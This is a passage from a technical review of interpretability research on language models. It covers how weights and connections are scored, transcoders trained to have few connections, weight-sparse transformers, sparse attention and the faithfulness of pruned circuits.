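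But the help is very unevenly distributed. The researchers estimate that 2.43% of the weights provide 90% of the total help, and that 13.6% provide 99%. The 2.43% amounts to about 8 million weights, nearly three times as many as the original model has parameters. If most of those weights were easy to interpret, this would still be a great advance on what researchers have now.

Turner and colleagues nevertheless suspect that no way of scoring weights will do much better than effectiveness. They think the problem is the basis, the set of units that the weights connect. The number of connections a computation needs can vary greatly with the basis. For example, they suggest that the model might sort tokens by language or part of speech and then apply a simple rule, such as that a token ending a word is followed by one beginning a new word.

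Suppose 1,000 tokens end words and 2,000 begin them. Representing the rule that a word-beginning token follows a word-ending one takes 1,000 × 2,000 = 2 million weights if the tokens are connected directly. With an extra unit for "a word has just ended", it takes only 3,000 weights, 1,000 into the unit and 2,000 out of it. All 2 million direct weights could be helpful, so even a perfect filter for helpful weights would keep them, and a reader would have to recognise a single rule spread across 2 million weights.

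This argument explains how a model could have a huge number of helpful weights and still be simple, but it doesn't show that this model is simple, because Turner and colleagues have not found the better basis. They also acknowledge that several of their transcoder's features are polysemantic and that the attention heads probably are too. A better transcoder might reduce the number of weights without changing the approach.

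The claim that better scores would not help much is also questionable. In the random sample, the total harm from the harmful weights was about 8% of the total benefit from the helpful ones. If the effects of single weights added up, keeping only the most helpful 2.43% would lose 10% of the benefit but remove nearly all the harm, so the loss and the gain would almost cancel. Pruning by effectiveness does much worse than this. However, the estimate is fragile because it depends on the roughly 190 most helpful weights in the sample, and real effects do not simply add up.

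The newline feature shows one reason why they might not. Its direct and attention-based position inputs nearly cancel, so removing either set alone could disturb the feature, while removing both would change little. Testing one weight at a time could therefore make both sets look useful. It can also make two weights that do the same job look unimportant, because removing either one has little effect even though the model needs at least one of them.

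### Learning a ranking for all the weights together

*Matryoshka attribution*, from September 2026, deals with such interactions by ranking all the weights jointly. The method gives every weight a score, which starts at zero, and then repeats three steps:

1. Choose at random how many weights to keep.
2. Run the model with the highest-scoring weights mostly intact and the others mostly suppressed.
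3. Adjust all the scores slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

Because the number of weights kept varies from step to step, the scores come to form a single ranking that an analyst can cut off at any point.

The researchers tested the method on the network with 128 features in 16 dimensions. Their only change was to fix the matrix that compresses the inputs at its starting values, because this reproduced the earlier results more reliably. The learned ranking identified the weights that matter far better than the raw weights, TWERA or co-activation did. Keeping only the top-ranked weights gave a lower loss than keeping all of them, because the ranking had put the harmful weights last.

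A gradient-based method recovered more of the real connections in A than the ranking that was best for lowering the loss, although it did worse when the researchers removed weights together. A pruned network can therefore predict well while misrepresenting which connections belong to the original algorithm. Researchers can check for this in a toy network by comparing the result with A, but a language model has no known true circuit to compare against.

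This result weakens the case that filters have reached their limit, but it comes from a network with about 16,000 virtual weights. Nobody appears to have tried the method on the one-layer language model, which would require learning 331 million scores. That should be feasible, since researchers routinely train models with many more parameters. Even if the learned ranking left only a few million weights, the word-ending example suggests that people might not be able to understand them, because a filter can delete connections but cannot combine 2 million of them into one rule.

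### Looking for better units

Parameter decomposition is one candidate for a better basis. It divides the model's weight matrices into simple parts, instead of training a transcoder to imitate their output. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) applied it to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They write each matrix as a sum of parts, each made from two vectors, and train a second network to predict which parts the model needs on each token. Removing any combination of the other parts should leave the output on that token unchanged. To enforce this, training searches for the combinations whose removal changes the output most.

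Braun and colleagues report that their method needs fewer active units than transcoders for the same accuracy and splits concepts into narrower pieces less often. It also handles attention, including computations that several heads share. This could matter for the global graph because attention accounts for more than 80% of the virtual weights in Turner and colleagues' model.

So far, though, Braun and colleagues have traced how the parts interact on particular inputs, much as attribution graphs do. Turner and colleagues point out that parts like these also pass information through the residual stream, so the virtual weights between them would contain similar interference. The better basis would therefore still need a filter, but with this basis the filter could discard the vast majority of weights and leave few enough to read.

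### How far one layer can stand for many

The one-layer model has only one set of transcoder features, so it has no weights between features. In the global graph of a larger model, every edge is a weight between features. Its closest equivalents in the one-layer model are the weights from tokens to features, which also act on something inside the model. These followed the same general pattern as the other weights, but were usually less effective and less helpful than the weights that act directly on the output.

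A connection's effectiveness would be harder to calculate in a deeper model, because a connection between two early features can affect the output through many later steps. Both ends of the connection would also depend on the quality of the transcoder, whereas the tokens in the "IN" example did not. The small model was still improving when training ended, and longer training might have changed the balance between helpful and harmful weights.

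The other obstacle is the amount of computation required. Testing the loss for every pair among 10 million features would take tens of trillions of measurements, and Olah and colleagues expect that transcoders may eventually need billions of features. Large models will therefore need scores that take little computation. In the one-layer model, effectiveness gave similar results to an adapted version of the expected attribution behind ERA, which is encouraging. Turner and colleagues advise against reading much into their choice of one over the other.

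A small test by Anthropic's Goel, Kauvar and Turner gives some idea of how informative such scores are. They collected ten groups of three to five features that looked alike. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer when they suppressed it. They then asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to have this effect. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, Claude scored 0.457 when it saw only each feature's top example texts. Adding the feature's strongest outgoing connections by TWERA improved this to 0.381. The connections contained some information about what the features do, but Claude still often ranked the wrong feature first.

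## Training models and transcoders to have few connections

When Turner and colleagues removed the least effective 85% of the connections in their one-layer model, about 50 million remained. Other researchers have tried to get a smaller graph by making connections scarce during training, in a transcoder's virtual weights, a language model's own weights or its attention. A model can work with far fewer connections than usual, but the clearest graphs come from small models that are very expensive to train.

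An ordinary transcoder is sparse only in its activations. Each feature is active on few tokens but can still have a nonzero weight to every later feature. The note *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, from the OpenAI project on sparse models, uses "circuit sparsity" to describe a graph in which most features are not connected to most others.

### Masking a transcoder's virtual weights

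In 2025 Drori, who later joined Anthropic's fellowship programme, trained sparsely connected transcoders for Pythia-70M, a six-layer open model. The set-up combines a CLT for the MLPs with sparse autoencoders for the attention outputs, so connections can also run through attention heads. Every virtual weight V(s, t) has a mask M(s, t), which is either 0 or 1. Leaving out constants, the target's activation is:

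a(t) = f(Σ M(s, t) × V(s, t) × a(s))

The sum covers all earlier features s, and f is the transcoder's activation function. A mask of 0 removes the connection on every input. Training adjusts a continuous score for each mask, because a value that can only be 0 or 1 can't be adjusted gradually. The mask is 1 when its score is above a cut-off. A penalty on the masks pushes most of them to 0. Because the masks don't depend on co-activation, they can keep an inhibitory connection that TWERA would have scored at zero.

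Training also runs the same features in the ordinary way, on the model's real activations, and keeps the two versions close. Otherwise, errors from early layers would disrupt later ones, and the sparse version might learn a mechanism unlike the model's. The sparse version still depends on the original model for its attention patterns and rescaling factors, and every feature still receives an unmasked contribution from the token embedding.

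Reconstruction error fell as Drori allowed more connections per feature, but it levelled off above the error of ordinary dictionaries because each layer's errors carry over to the next even when no connection is masked. Many features were also dead, meaning they never became active. This happened in ordinary dictionaries too, which suggests a basic training problem, but the sparse version had more dead features.

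Drori then looked at a version with a median of about 100 connections per feature, taking the first three live features from each of four dictionaries rather than choosing clear examples. Most had a recognisable theme, such as function definitions or capitalised words after "of", and many of their strongest connections made sense, but one feature had no discernible pattern. The feature for words after "of" had 169 incoming connections, which is still a lot to read. Drori doubted that these graphs gave much more insight than the largest virtual weights of an ordinary dictionary, but did not compare the two. Without that comparison, we cannot tell whether masking removed the interference or only left the same readable connections at the top of the list.

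Memory is the main obstacle to a larger test. The number of masks grows with the square of the number of features, so a CLT with 10 million features would need tens of trillions. Drori suggested training without masks at first, then using co-occurrence statistics to choose perhaps 1,000 candidate sources per feature. That would cut the number of masks to about 10 billion, but it could miss inhibitory connections, as TWERA does.

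Feature splitting could also keep the graph dense. A target that responds to animals might need separate connections from features for elephants, lizards and cats if the dictionary has no general animal feature. Drori expected obvious gains in readability only below about 20 connections per feature, and splitting would make that hard to reach.

Of the designs that train for sparsity, this one is the most directly relevant to ordinary models because it leaves the language model unchanged. A sparse graph that accurately reproduced the model's activations would be good evidence that the dense graph contains many unnecessary connections. The reconstructions were too poor to show this, but they don't show that the connections are necessary either.

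### Language models with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) made the language model itself sparse. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero. The share of weights allowed to be nonzero shrank gradually, usually over the first half of training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

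These models need no transcoder. The nodes of the graph are single neurons, single attention channels, and the points where a component reads from or writes to a residual channel (one dimension of the residual stream). Each edge is one nonzero weight.

Virtual weights between neurons become sparse as a result. Suppose the residual stream has 2,048 channels, and each neuron writes to four and reads from four, all chosen at random. An earlier neuron can affect a later one directly only if they share a channel, which has a probability of about 4 × 4 / 2,048, or 0.8%, so more than 99% of the virtual weights would be exactly zero. The note on kinds of sparsity therefore describes weight sparsity as a way to be sure that a model has no interference weights. That claim is slightly too strong, because Gao and colleagues found that some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other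 functions.

To find circuits, the team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations. For each task, they trained a mask over the nodes to keep as few as possible while holding the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to about 86% probability on the correct answer. They fixed every deleted node at its average activation over the training data.

The simplest circuit they describe closes a string in Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it:

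1. In the first MLP, one neuron is positive on both kinds of opening quotation mark. Another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the output of the first neuron to find the opening mark.
3. The head copies the output of the other neuron to the current token, where a positive value promotes a double closing mark and a negative value promotes a single one.

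The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its two neurons and two attention channels have only 41 edges in all, including those outside the circuit, so Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could understand it without knowing the task in advance. They are less hopeful about their other two examples. In the circuit that tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, the main components have 100 edges. In the circuit that counts nested brackets, the six main channels have 283 edges, and parts omitted from the description have another 1,217. The team chose all three tasks because their circuits looked simple, and each took roughly a day of a researcher's time.

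The bracket circuit also predicted a mistake. It measures nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text so far, so a long list should dilute the signal. The full sparse model failed to close long nested lists correctly, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence that the circuit describes something the full sparse model does. It also suggests that dense models count brackets in a similar way, although two different mechanisms could fail on the same lists.

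### Circuit size and the cost of sparsity

On average across the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with a similar loss on the training data. Removing a circuit's few nodes from the full sparse model severely reduced the model's performance on the task, so the nodes were necessary as well as sufficient.

For a model of fixed total size, setting more weights to zero gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improves both. However, sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability, partly because the fastest units in a graphics processor multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros waste most of that capacity.

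Gao and colleagues could not keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Barez and colleagues still listed this as a problem in November 2026. The dense graphs of ordinary models are therefore avoidable for simple tasks in small models, but nobody has shown that a model as capable as Haiku could have a readable graph.

### Small circuits that mislead

A pruned circuit can perform a task in a way that the full model does not. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained two-layer models on simple stories like those written for children to check the OpenAI results. The main finding, that sparse models have smaller circuits than dense ones, mostly replicated. It held for all the sparse models on two pronoun tasks, but for only two of the three on a question-mark task. The circuits also looked readable.

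Drori then pruned a model for a nonsense task. After "when leo went to the woods," the correct next word was "is", and after the same words about Rita it was "when". About 30 nodes were enough for an accuracy above 95%. The ordinary version, where the correct word is "he" or "she", took about 10. Pruning had still produced a compact circuit for a task the model had no reason to learn.

Circuits for sensible tasks could be misleading too. In one model, an attention head attended from the last word to the person's name. In the pruned version, the same head attended equally to every word and worked only because the remaining nodes were nearly inactive except on names. The circuit therefore omitted the step in which the full model finds the name. Pruning also changed the roles of some nodes. One signalled the gender of the first name in the pruned model, but in the full model its activation on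 the final word did not depend on that name.

The most serious test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", which should continue with "him". The two people had opposite genders in every sentence Drori used for pruning, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of these circuits used the opposite-gender rule and failed when both people had the same gender. The full model got 81% of the same-gender sentences right, so it could not have been relying on that rule.

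One cause may be the rescaling of the residual stream. Deleting most nodes makes the stream smaller, and the final rescaling then magnifies whatever is left, so a few nodes that originally contributed little can determine the answer. When Drori fixed the rescaling factors at their values in the full model, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better in one model but worse in another.

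An important difference from OpenAI's experiments is that Drori set deleted nodes to zero instead of to their averages, because this gave smaller circuits. Drori later thought that averages might have been more faithful. With averages, even the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. Someone replying to Drori, apparently from the OpenAI team, called the evidence about changed roles "very crisp" but was surprised that zeros gave smaller circuits, since the team had generally found the opposite.

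OpenAI's checks address part of the objection. The successful prediction about long lists would be surprising if the bracket circuit were unrelated to the full model. Showing that a circuit's nodes are necessary is weaker evidence, because a node can be necessary even if its description is wrong. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't meet the stricter standard of causal scrubbing, under which an analyst should be able to replace an irrelevant node's activation with any value it takes on real text, not just its average.

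In another reply, a developer of parameter decomposition reported similar trouble with pruned graphs of that kind. With enough nodes to choose from, pruning can delete sets whose effects cancel in a way that produces the right answer. The developer suggested letting an adversary restore any of the deleted nodes and accepting a circuit only if it still works in the worst case. Drori expects attribution graphs to be more faithful than these circuits because pruning an attribution graph does not directly optimise the model's loss, but has not tested this.

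The objection concerns how researchers extract circuits, and Drori is clear that it does not count against sparse training itself. A sparse model's full graph consists of its real weights, but even Drori's small sparse models have between 0.5 and 1.3 million of them.

### Testing single weights on all kinds of text

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied what individual weights do across a model's whole range of text, which let them avoid pruning. Their study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), covers OpenAI's sparse code model, a sparse and a dense model from Drori's project, and Pythia-70M. They set each sampled MLP weight to zero and recorded where the predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short Python functions to predict where the weight matters, using conditions such as "the current token is *import* or *from*".

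To test a function, they restored the weight only where the function said it mattered, and then only where it said it did not. Suppose removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it in the predicted places recovers 0.0009 and restoring it everywhere else recovers 0.0001, the function accounts for 90% of the effect. A weight passed if its function accounted for at least 75% in this way and applied to no more than half of the text. For the strictest count, the function also had to hold up reliably across ten new samples of text:

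| Model | Nonzero weights that passed |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 0.4% |

The comparison between Drori's two models is the most informative because they share an architecture and training text. Sparse training made individual weights much easier to describe, without anyone choosing a task first. In OpenAI's model, one neuron that responds to numbers has nine nonzero input weights, and separate weights handle numbers with one, two and three digits.

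At least 85% of the nonzero weights still failed. Some may have failed only because the functions could test little beyond nearby tokens, so they could not express a condition such as "inside an unfinished string". The percentages also depend on which language model writes the functions, though the four models rank in the same order regardless. A function that predicts when a weight matters doesn't explain what the weight contributes. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim have described parts of the graph, but an analyst would still have to work out how those parts combine.

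### Cutting attention connections after training

Sparse training from scratch is too expensive for large models, but researchers can make an existing model's attention sparse. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this with GPT-2 and OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They gave each attention connection, meaning one token attending to another through one head, a gate that is either open or closed. The gate opens with probability:

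P(open) = σ(q · k)

Here q and k are the vectors the head computes for the two tokens, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Further training reduced the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's loss near a chosen target.

| Model | Loss before | Loss after | Connections still active |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.24 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

The loss barely changed in GPT-2. In OLMo it rose, which means the probability of the correct token fell by about 5% on average, but results on standard benchmarks stayed close to the original model's.

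The sparse models had smaller circuits. Depending on the task, the circuits that accounted for 90% of a model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer attention heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention connections. When GPT-2 had to copy a letter from earlier in a sequence, the number of heads fell from 61 to nine.

The team also trained CLTs on both versions of GPT-2 to see which heads carry the influence of one feature on another. Across ten attribution graphs, an edge in the sparse version depended on 3.4 times fewer heads, and 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens within heads, than an edge in the original. Closed gates contribute exactly zero, so the analysis took minutes per graph instead of hours. On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80% of the influence from the features for "large" to the answer "small",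 compared with more than 40 in the original model.

This makes attention easier to trace on a single prompt, which was one of the main difficulties for Kamath and colleagues. But the gates open and close depending on the text, so the global graph does not become sparse. There are still as many fixed weights between features, and as many possible routes through heads, as before. Draye and colleagues lacked the resources to train CLTs for OLMo, so their evidence about features comes only from GPT-2, on sequences of 64 tokens.

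It is also unclear how well the simpler circuits describe the original models. The 52 heads that GPT-2 no longer needed for copying may already have been redundant, or further training may have moved their function into the remaining nine. A toy model from the same study shows how much the training method could matter. With sparse attention, it added two-digit numbers by attending to the matching digits and then, where necessary, to a carried digit. The graph of addition in Haiku has no carrying step, though the two models differ in many other ways.

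### Linking sparse models to dense ones

To connect the two kinds of model directly, Gao and colleagues trained a four-layer sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" at each layer that translate activations between the two. They trained the models to work even when a bridge replaced one model's activations partway through with activations translated from the other. The team then changed the sparse model's node for the type of quotation mark and carried the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

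The dense model therefore has a direction that corresponds to the sparse model's node, at least for quotation marks. The experiment does not show that the dense model computes this direction through the same connections. The researchers also used the bridges to train the sparse model to match the dense one, which makes this agreement more likely.

Circuits in sparse and dense models are harder to match without bridges. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse versions of one transformer to predict steps in simple logical proofs. Groups of connections in the dense model's circuits overlapped little, sometimes close to chance, with those in a model in which 75% of the weights were zero. The attention heads in the circuits seemed to overlap much more, but this depended on how the researchers broke ties between heads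 with equal scores. Similar behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a circuit found in a sparse model also exists in a dense one.

A different approach starts from the dense model's own weights. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a weight matrix W as a product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ A × B

Each unit between A and B reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. The method chooses the entries of A and B so that their product gives nearly the same results as W on a small sample of text. It matched the original model as well as a transcoder did, with less than 1% as much data, and its circuits for chosen tasks had fewer connections. It worked on models as large as Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters.

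Dense weights can thus contain sparser structure than they appear to. But Yan and colleagues replaced only one matrix at a time in the larger models. When they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2, the errors built up, and they had to train the remaining entries further. They also selected circuits by fixing the other units at their average values, so Drori's objection could apply here too.

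Ordinary neurons may be a better starting point than researchers had assumed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al.) reports that MLP neurons in ordinary models give circuits as sparse as those made from sparse autoencoder features. This result weakens one argument for special training, which is that neurons are unusable. However, a circuit for one behaviour can be small even when each of its neurons has thousands of other connections, and anyone reading the global graph would still have to explain those connections.
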